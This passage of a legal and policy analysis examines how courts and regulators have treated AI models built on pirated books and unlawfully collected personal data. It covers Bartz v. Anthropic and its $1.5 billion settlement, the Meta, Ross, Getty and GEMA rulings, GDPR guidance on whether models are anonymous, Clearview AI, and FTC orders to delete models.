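Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for one purpose, to train models. Alsup instead treated training, scanning and keeping the pirated files as separate uses and applied the four factors to each. The table below follows the summary in the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

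| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of bought books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative" and compared it to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the plaintiffs' books, as the authors claimed. This did not change the result, because Anthropic's software filtered Claude's answers and the authors did not allege that any customer had received a copy. The authors also feared that Claude would help people write many competing books, but Alsup did not regard that as the kind of harm copyright law prevents.

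The scans were fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned each paper copy, destroyed it and kept one digital copy in its place, so the number of copies did not increase, and it did not share the scans outside the company.

That justification did not cover the pirated files. Anthropic pointed to older cases in which companies had copied video games to work out how to make compatible products, but Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that those companies had bought the game cartridges first. Anthropic had also kept books that it had decided never to train on, which made it hard to argue that the library was only a step towards training.

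Buying the same titles in 2024 did not make Anthropic's earlier downloads legal. Each download had already infringed copyright, and a purchase gave the company rights only over the new paper copy. Alsup said the purchases might reduce the damages.

The downloads also did not make the training unlawful. Some training copies came from pirated files, but Alsup did not sort them by source, because the question for each use was what Anthropic did with the text. In the terms used earlier, the taint extended to the library but not to the models. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) notes that the court did not rule on a company that downloads pirated books only to train on them. Alsup doubted that anyone could justify doing so when the books were for sale.

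### The settlement

A trial on the pirated library would have followed. Only six of the pirated titles belonged to the three authors, and a court can award at most $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so by themselves they could have won no more than $900,000. In July 2025 Alsup let them sue on behalf of other copyright owners, and the following month Anthropic agreed to settle.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Under its terms, Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before costs. The settlement covers books that were in the LibGen or PiLiMi files Anthropic downloaded, had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number, and were registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits.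 Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but many were duplicates, and the owners of unregistered books got nothing.

Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies of the listed books, but it does not have to alter or delete any model. One objector asked for models to be deleted, and Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the settlement. (American regulators have forced companies to delete models built on personal data.)

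Anthropic also stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The statement does not mention Books3. Alsup had found that the company trained various models on portions of both LibGen and PiLiMi, but both claims can be true if Anthropic never released those models. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's claim. During the lawsuit, the company handed over a spreadsheet showing what data had gone into each model, then took it back, and the two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled.

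In return, the owners of the listed books gave up their claims over copying and training up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over Claude's past or future outputs and over any later copying.

Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works by April 2026. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. That leaves roughly $3,127 for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force usually have to split this equally with the publisher. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four payment instalments, the last due in September 2027.

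By early September the order faced three appeals. Two came from law firms that want a share of the fees. The third came from an author who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things, and it could delay payment for everyone. About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out were pursuing their own lawsuits.

### Whether $1.5 billion deters

The settlement gives an actual value for *F*, the penalty in the deterrence condition *pF* + *D* > *G*. The table compares it with what a jury could have awarded for the same works. The last column uses Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to a securities filing, or about $185 million a day.

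| Sum per work | Total for 482,460 works | Days of revenue, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million | 2 |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion | 8 |
| $30,000, the maximum if not wilful | $14.5 billion | 78 |
| $150,000, the maximum if wilful | $72.4 billion | 392 |

The settlement was about four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 percent of the maximum. Neither side could be sure of the outcome at trial. A verdict near the maximum might have ruined Anthropic, but a higher court might well have struck it down, because judges have worried that statutory damages become unconstitutionally large when many people sue together.

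The gain, *G*, is harder to estimate. Suppose that buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $20 and that the pirate libraries held five million different titles. Anthropic would then have saved $100 million by downloading them. A $1.5 billion penalty would deter that if the chance of having to pay it were above about 7 percent, which looks like strong deterrence.

But *D*, the cost of delay, has the opposite sign here, because pirating books saves time while smuggling chips through hidden routes loses it. Anthropic had its first pirated books in early 2021 and did not start buying books in bulk until 2024. If having the books three years sooner was worth $500 million, an invented figure, the break-even chance rises to 40 percent.

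The timing of the penalty weakens it further. Anthropic had no product on sale when it downloaded the books. In June 2025 Alsup put its annual revenue at over $1 billion, and by that figure the settlement cost more than a year's sales. By late 2026 the settlement equalled about eight days of revenue, though the company was making an operating loss. A start-up with no product yet can reason that it will have to pay only if it succeeds, when it will have the money, because a failed company has nothing to collect.

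In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal under which a technology company would reportedly pay $5,000 a title to train AI on their books for three years. At that price, licences for all the listed works would have cost $2.4 billion, more than the settlement. Under Alsup's ruling, though, a developer can buy a used copy instead of a licence, so piracy saves it much less than the licence fee.

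Anthropic began buying books after authors sued OpenAI and Meta over pirated books in 2023, but before Bartz and the other plaintiffs sued it in August 2024. This is some evidence that the threat of liability was enough to change where the company got its books, though it went on collecting the same kind of books.

### Judging a download by its purpose

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had tried to license books from publishers before it turned to pirate collections, including LibGen. Thirteen authors argued that the downloads were unlawful regardless of how Meta later used the books. Chhabria disagreed, holding that the court must judge a download in light of its ultimate purpose. Because Meta had downloaded the books to train its Llama models, a purpose he considered highly transformative, he found the downloading transformative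 too.

Chhabria treated the pirate source as relevant. It could have counted against Meta if the downloads had helped keep the pirate sites going, but the authors offered no evidence that they had.

Chhabria took a much harder line against developers than Alsup did on the market for books. He thought a model that can produce endless romance novels might destroy the market for those written by people, and that such harm would make training without permission unlawful in many cases. Meta won because the authors suing it had barely argued this point. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the decision this way: training is usually not fair use, but Meta escaped through "poor lawyering". As of July 2026 the fair use ruling had not gone to appeal, and a trial was still to come on other issues, including whether Meta also distributed books. The file-sharing software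 it used can upload pieces of a file while downloading the rest.

Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer should buy its books and can then train on them freely. But under Judge Chhabria's, buying the books may not help, because the outcome depends on whether the model's output will compete with them. Developers could also draw a less welcome lesson from the rulings, that they should download only what they will train on and delete the files promptly.

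### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first ruling on AI training by an American appeals court came on 29 September 2026, in a case about a much simpler system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, was building a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, according to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor and its subcontractor drew on thousands of headnotes to write the questions.

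The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the appeals court upheld this. Ross's product displayed only court opinions, which nobody owns, so its users never saw Thomson Reuters' writing. Output free of copied text had helped Anthropic, but it did not save Ross, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct rival. Ross advertised its product as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The decision therefore rested on how Ross used the headnotes, and Ross would probably have lost even if it had copied them through a paid Westlaw subscription.

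How far the ruling extends is unclear. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court was careful to say its ruling did not concern generative AI, the kind that writes new text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than novels and that Ross competed more directly than a chatbot does. Both sides still read the decision broadly. Madigan (2026), writing for an alliance of copyright owners, takes the view stated in the title *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few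 ways to express an idea.

Earlier in the year, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) described an emerging consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. *Ross* is compatible with that view, since a search engine for lawyers is not a general-purpose model. A developer that trains a specialised model on a competitor's material faces greater legal risk.

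### Whether a model is itself a copy

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled, a week apart, on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The answer affects whether infringement can extend beyond training. If the weights contain copies, anyone who downloads an open-weight model also copies the books or songs in it, whereas if they don't, the unlawful copying ended when training did.

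The London case was *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It then relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy", which is close to a rule on stolen goods. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they did not store Getty's pictures. Smith later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

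The sizes involved make that finding plausible. An early version of Stable Diffusion took up about 4 gigabytes, and its developers had trained it on roughly 2 billion images:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{images}} = 2\ \text{bytes per image}$$

Two bytes are too few to store a photograph, but a model can still memorise a few pictures that appear many times in its training data. Researchers have extracted about a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion.

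The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced recognisable versions of them in response to simple requests. The court held that the lyrics were therefore present in the model's weights, and that spreading a text across billions of numbers still reproduces it. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this does not cover keeping the text inside the model. It ruled for GEMA on most points, and OpenAI could appeal.

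The two courts applied different laws to different facts. GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics, while in London nobody claimed that the weights stored Getty's photographs. Whether a model is a copy may vary from work to work. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, meaning it was more likely than not to continue a passage word for word, but little of most other books they tested. This complicates Utsunomiya and colleagues' argument that weights are copies, because it supports the argument for famous works but gives little help to an obscure novelist.

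In the United States the question matters less, because Alsup assumed that the models held copies and excused them anyway.

The British ruling also makes the law easy to avoid. A developer can train a model in a country with looser rules and then bring the weights to Britain, provided the weights do not reproduce the works.

### Disclosure of training data

Authors cannot sue over copying they don't know about. In *Bartz*, the full extent of the downloads came out only when the parties exchanged evidence. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues of titles and book numbers, which helped the authors because lawyers could match them to copyright registrations. Books3 had only file names, and the settlement does not cover it.

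Examining the finished model would not have revealed the piracy. A test might show that a model can recite a novel, but the words are the same whether the developer bought the novel or pirated it. Detecting piracy therefore depends on records, and two laws now require developers to publish some of them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and say whether they licensed data or generated it with other models. They must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by volume of content. Small companies must list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. Providers do not have to list individual works. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement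 since August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets. The description must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Elon Musk's xAI sued at the end of 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

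Both laws rely on developers to report on themselves. A company that had torrented five million books could name the source, leave it out or describe it vaguely. A false summary would at least add a second offence, and might give an employee something specific to report. The laws probably work better against careless developers than against determined ones. They probably also help owners of large websites, who can look for their domain in a list, more than individual authors.

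### Clean data and dangerous capability

None of these rulings depended on what a model can do. Copyright law changed the price of the data and, for Anthropic, where it came from. Anthropic's pirated and scanned copies of a textbook contained the same text, so a model would have learned the same things from either. Alsup noted that the company could have done without books if it had spent more on staff writers and extra rounds of training.

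None of the rulings is publicly known to have delayed a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval. Copyright litigation clearly helped to end only one AI product, Ross's search engine for court opinions, which posed very little risk of harm. Ross closed it in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

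Requiring developers to pay for data benefits publishers and the largest AI companies, because a bill that is trivial for those companies can keep out a university or a small firm. Developers can also use free material. Kandpal and colleagues, in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it, each with seven billion weights. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size, which is respectable for small models but far from the frontier.

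Some people argue that strict copyright rules make the world less safe by handicapping American developers in a race. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross told the appeals court that fair use in AI training is "paramount" to national security. Anthropic's settlement gives that argument little support, since it cost the company money but did not affect its models. The argument would be stronger if a court ordered a developer to destroy a frontier model or to license every work used to train it.

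Copyright might still incidentally limit a model's dangerous abilities, because many papers on virology and toxicology are behind publishers' paywalls, and a developer that stopped using pirate libraries would lose easy access to them. But copyright protects only a paper's wording, so anyone can use the facts in it, and a developer with a subscription can read it lawfully.

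## Personal data: unlawful collection, purpose limits and orders to delete models

Much of what developers scrape from the web is about real people. European law gives someone who complained about a landlord on a forum in 2009 some control over what companies do with the post. Privacy scholars have long disagreed about whether the law should regulate how such data is collected or how it is used. AI makes the question harder, because a company can collect data for one reason, train a model on it and then use the model for something else.

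### The argument over collection and use

The best-known official case for regulating use is *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), by PCAST, a council of scientists and executives that advised President Obama. It recommended that policy focus more on what people do with data and less on how they collect it. A "use" in the report is a specific event that can harm someone, such as an insurer turning down an applicant because of their medical records.

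The council thought nobody could know at the time of collection what a dataset would reveal, since that may depend on combining it with other data or on methods not yet invented. Consent doesn't help much, because hardly anyone reads privacy notices, and deletion is unreliable when copies sit on many machines. Analysis harms nobody until someone acts on the result. Landau (2015), in *Science*, also considered consent unrealistic, because people would have to make so many complex decisions.

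Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft and a member of the PCAST working group, proposed enforcing use rules by putting each piece of personal data in an encrypted "wrapper" that listed its permitted uses. A program would need permission to open the wrapper. Regulators would audit the programs, and misuse would be a serious crime. Mundie based the idea on the software that stops people from copying films they have bought.

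American law already restricted some uses of data. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good* mentions the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which stops health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic data. Legislators wrote that rule, but Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar at Berkeley, objected that the newer proposals would let businesses decide which uses were acceptable. He added that companies could attack limits on use as limits on free speech, in a passage reproduced in Library Chronicles' *Data use regulation* (2014). They had a precedent in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing drugs.

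Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, calls the case for regulating only use "big data exceptionalism". Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, argues that this case suits the dominant companies' business model suspiciously well and exaggerates what the public would lose from limits on collection. In a lecture reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016), Nissenbaum gave the example of Google's Street View vans, which picked up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals while photographing streets. Google did nothing wrong by collecting those signals if only their use matters.

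Nissenbaum also objected to the power that collection creates. According to Schneier's summary in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (2016), she argued that a company with a large file on someone can interfere in that person's life, and that this power is a harm even if the company never uses it. A more practical reply to Mundie, *Data Minding*, points out that organisations cannot abuse or lose data they never collected.

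The replies seem stronger for AI training than they were for the databases of 2014. Mundie's wrapper could record that a photograph is for medical research only, but once a program has opened the wrapper and trained a model on the photograph, the weights don't carry that label. But a limit on collection comes too late for the billions of pages that companies have already copied.

### How the GDPR regulates both

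The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, applies to everything a company does with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. The company needs one of six lawful bases, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. It must also collect the data for a stated purpose and may not later use it for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation.

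Suppose a dentist in Ghent collects patients' phone numbers to remind them of appointments. Passing the numbers to a toothpaste company for advertising would probably be incompatible with that purpose. If a burglar copied the numbers from the dentist's computer, the burglar would have no lawful basis for holding them, so even a harmless use would be unlawful. The requirement of a lawful basis is therefore partly a rule about origin. Purpose limitation is a rule about use, but the uses it permits depend on the collector's original purpose.

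Developers who scrape the web have little choice of lawful basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed them in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). It thinks consent will hardly ever work, because a scraper has no contact with the people whose data it takes. People do not consent to scraping by posting something publicly, or by running a website without the file that asks automated programs to keep out. Developers therefore usually have to rely on legitimate interest. To do so, a developer must clearly state a lawful interest and show both that it needs the personal data and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The EDPB also expects developers to skip sites that clearly object to scraping and sites used mainly by children.

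The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people that it has their data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. For example, the EDPB says a developer can publish a notice on its website if it collects twenty years of posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers. The developer must instead tell each person if it collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses. The exception makes sense, but it may give the largest and least selective scrapers the lightest duty to notify. Regulators do count scale against them when weighing the competing interests.

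### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR applies to a finished model only if the model contains personal data. In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that a large language model stores none, because its weights record only relationships between fragments of words. The Irish regulator, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position.

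The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which found that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data and that a user could get such data by asking questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Some models are designed in a way that fails this test, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

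A large language model may have trouble passing this test. In 2023 researchers led by Milad Nasr asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to reproduce training data instead, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI then restricted such requests, but this did not remove the passages from the model's weights.

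"Insignificant" is also hard to apply at scale, and the EDPB did not attach a number to it. Suppose a model reveals something about a person in its training data once in a million answers. If a service gives a billion answers a day, it will do so

$$10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000$$

times a day. The chance is tiny for any one user but not for the people in the data. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the campaign group EDRi told Euronews (2024) that it was unrealistic to draw the line so finely. She also expected national regulators to apply it inconsistently.

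### One company in three scenarios

The EDPB then considered what happens when a developer builds a model on data it had no lawful basis to process. Suppose Brightmoor, an invented company in Dublin, scrapes three million posts from a renters' forum, many of them containing names and addresses. It uses the posts to train a chatbot that drafts letters to landlords, and the Irish regulator finds it had no lawful basis for processing the data.

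In the first scenario, Brightmoor runs the chatbot itself and the model still contains personal data, so a user who types in a tenant's name sometimes gets that tenant's old complaints. The regulator can fine Brightmoor and order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order Brightmoor to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. Without such an order, running the chatbot is not automatically unlawful. But if Brightmoor relies on legitimate interest to run it, the regulator has to take the unlawful scraping into account, for instance because the tenants would never have expected such a use.

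In the second scenario, Brightmoor supplies the same model to a letting agency in Lyon, which runs it on its own computers. Each company is responsible for what it does with the data. The agency should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation, and it should check more thoroughly if the model poses more risk to the tenants. It cannot claim not to have known about a published decision against Brightmoor. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, developers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the agency could not rely on that declaration alone. The agency is a little like the hospital that unknowingly buys a stolen model, except that under data protection law the agency should ask questions first.

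In the third scenario, Brightmoor alters the model until nobody can get tenants' data out of it, and can prove this. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model, so the unlawful scraping does not make its later use unlawful, whether by Brightmoor or anyone else. The regulator can still act against Brightmoor over the scraping. The GDPR still applies to any names and addresses that customers later type into the chatbot.

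Brightmoor would then keep a model that writes good letters to landlords because of posts the company had no right to use. Utsunomiya and colleagues' copyright argument for penalising the model anyway applies less well here, because data protection law exists to protect the people in the data, and an anonymous model arguably no longer affects them. But if companies can keep such models, they have an incentive to scrape first and anonymise only if somebody complains.

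National law can be stricter. The EDPB pointed to a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data that a company has processed in violation of the rules. Such data is tainted much like a stolen car.

### Later rulings and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. An EU agency had passed people's comments to consultants under code numbers, and only the agency could link the numbers to names. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the EDPB has since adopted this approach in draft guidelines. Brightmoor's model might therefore be personal data for Brightmoor, which has the weights and the original posts, but anonymous for a customer who sees only filtered answers. The developer of an open-weight model would find it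 harder to argue that the model is anonymous for its users, because anyone can attack the weights for as long as they like.

Courts have been fairly receptive to AI training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta had a legitimate interest. In December 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without a proper lawful basis. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign, but not to delete a model. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026.

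The European Commission wants to make training easier still. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest. It would allow small amounts of sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to avoid them. It would also narrow the definition of personal data along the lines of the court's ruling. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition. Negotiations were continuing in July 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026). If the amendments pass, fewer models will have an unlawful origin.

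### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has broken rules on collecting personal data in many countries and is still in business. Its software gathers photographs of faces from social networks, news sites and other public pages. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. When a police officer uploads a photograph, the software finds the closest lists and returns the matching pictures with links to their sources, which often reveal the person's name. In 2024 the Dutch regulator said Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photographs.

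Few people knew about Clearview until *The New York Times* described it in January 2020. Europeans then began asking the company for copies of their data and complaining to regulators.

| Regulator | Date of fine | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million | No public sign of payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in dispute in late 2025 |
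| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No public sign of payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The penalties from the four EU countries total €95.7 million, a large sum for a company that its shareholders' lawyers might have valued at a few hundred million dollars. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The GDPR does cover foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, but a regulator in The Hague cannot seize a bank account in New York, and American courts do not generally collect other governments' fines. In the deterrence condition, the fine *F* was therefore large, but *p*, the chance of having to pay it, was close to zero. In October 2025 the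 campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the European authorities.

A British tribunal cancelled the United Kingdom's fine against Clearview in 2023 because the company served only foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The police were within the regulator's jurisdiction and had a budget to pay from. American export officials take the same approach when they put pressure on data centres in Malaysia, which they can reach more easily than the companies in China they want to control.

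The most effective restriction on Clearview came from Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written consent before collecting someone's faceprint, and it lets individuals sue. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case brought under the Act by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed never again to offer its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States, and not to serve any customer in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

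Clearview had broken a rule about collection, but the remedy mostly limited who could use the database. Clearview kept it, and police forces in other states could still search it. That may have been a sensible compromise, since a jealous ex-partner or a shopkeeper with a grudge faces fewer checks than a police department, but it did little for people who mainly feared the police.

In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. Because the company could not afford a large payment, the settlement gave the people whose photographs it had collected without permission a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million. They would therefore get more money if Clearview's business grew.

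### The EU's ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the GDPR, the ban does not involve weighing a company's interests against other people's.

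The ban combines both kinds of rule because it depends on how a company gets the photographs and on what the database is for. According to the European Commission's guidelines, scraping faces to train an image generator falls outside the ban if the system does not identify anyone. The wording covers creating or expanding a database but does not mention searching an existing one, so a company with 30 billion photographs might argue that it can keep selling searches if it stops collecting. The GDPR would still apply, but regulators would have the same difficulty collecting fines from companies abroad.

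Clearview's database of scraped photographs poses more danger than its model. A face recognition model trained only on photographs of paid volunteers could identify strangers just as well if it were run over the scraped photographs, but it could not identify anyone without them. Deleting the database would therefore remove most of the danger, whereas a language model keeps its abilities after its developer deletes the training files.

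### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but it has gone further in making companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, has done this repeatedly. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a fraudster give up profits.

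The FTC first ordered a company to delete its algorithms in 2019, in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data under false pretences. The company was already bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect. The first important case against a working business involved Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. The company used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

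The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the faceprints it had made without proper consent, and any models it had developed with users' photographs or faceprints. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Earlier settlements had let companies keep such models.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
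|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition | Photographs, faceprints and face recognition models |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Collecting children's data without parents' consent in a diet app | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collecting pupils' data without proper consent | Models built on that data |
| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff watch customers' home videos and training on them without consent | Certain videos, and models derived from them |
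| Rite Aid, 2023 | Falsely flagging shoppers as thieves with face recognition | Photographs, and models derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing data while promising privacy | The data, and algorithms derived from it |

Most of these orders punished unlawful collection or broken promises, but the case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was mainly about how it used face recognition. Its system compared shoppers with a list of suspected thieves, and employees followed or searched people who had been wrongly matched. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it tell outside companies to delete what they had built from its images. Deletion orders can therefore enforce rules on how data is used as well as rules on how it is obtained.

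The companies typically had to confirm deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement, but the public does not get a list of the models or their value, so it is hard to know what was destroyed. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already introduced a new model that did not use the app's photographs, so the order may have deleted only an old model. WW also paid $1.5 million, a small amount for a company with annual sales of about $1 billion.

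A company may also have passed the data to others before a regulator acts. In 2014 the dating service OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, an AI company. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner only in 2026, and the settlement did not bind Clarifai. Clarifai still reportedly deleted the photographs and the models it had trained on them, twelve years after receiving the photographs.

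### Why no frontier model has been deleted

A deletion order against a frontier model would be far more expensive than any of these. Suppose 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set is unlawfully collected personal data. That is 15 billion tokens, enough to fill well over 100,000 books, but nobody can cleanly remove their influence from the weights. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without them, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The EDPB expects regulators to consider the seriousness of the violation, the risk to people, and technical and financial feasibility before ordering a model deleted, and such an order would be hard to defend if only 0.1 percent of the data were unlawful.

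Developers could reduce the retraining needed to remove someone's data from a model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method in which the developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one person asks for deletion, the developer has to retrain only the model trained on the part containing that person's data, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining all 20. Twenty small models generally perform worse than one large one, however, so a frontier developer would have to accept a large loss in performance before anyone had asked for deletion.

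The FTC's legal position is also weaker against companies that scrape data. Everalbum had misled its own customers, but an AI company has usually promised nothing to the people whose blogs it scrapes. The FTC would have to argue that the scraping was unfair, and a wealthy developer would probably fight the case. Most of the deletion orders came from settlements, and no court has tested whether the FTC could impose one on a frontier developer that refused. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023, partly over its handling of personal data, but no deletion order has followed. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review past investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation.

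Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Anthropic's copyright settlement, for example, left its models intact.

It can also be unclear whether a deletion order covers successor models. The order against Everalbum covered models that the company had developed "in whole or in part" with users' data. If a frontier developer had trained its newest model on answers from an older one built with unlawfully collected data, similar wording might cover both. A narrower order would remove only the older model, which the developer may have been about to retire. Neither order could recall weights that had already been published.

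Even a successful order to delete a model would reduce frontier risk only by chance. Deletion would remove any dangerous abilities the model had, but regulators would have chosen the model because of how its developer handled personal data, such as photographs or medical histories.

### Purpose limitation for trained models

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose applying privacy law's purpose limitation rule to AI models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), they argue that the GDPR stops being effective when a developer anonymises the training data or the model. Anyone can then reuse the model for purposes the people in the data never had in mind, such as pricing insurance or screening job applicants.

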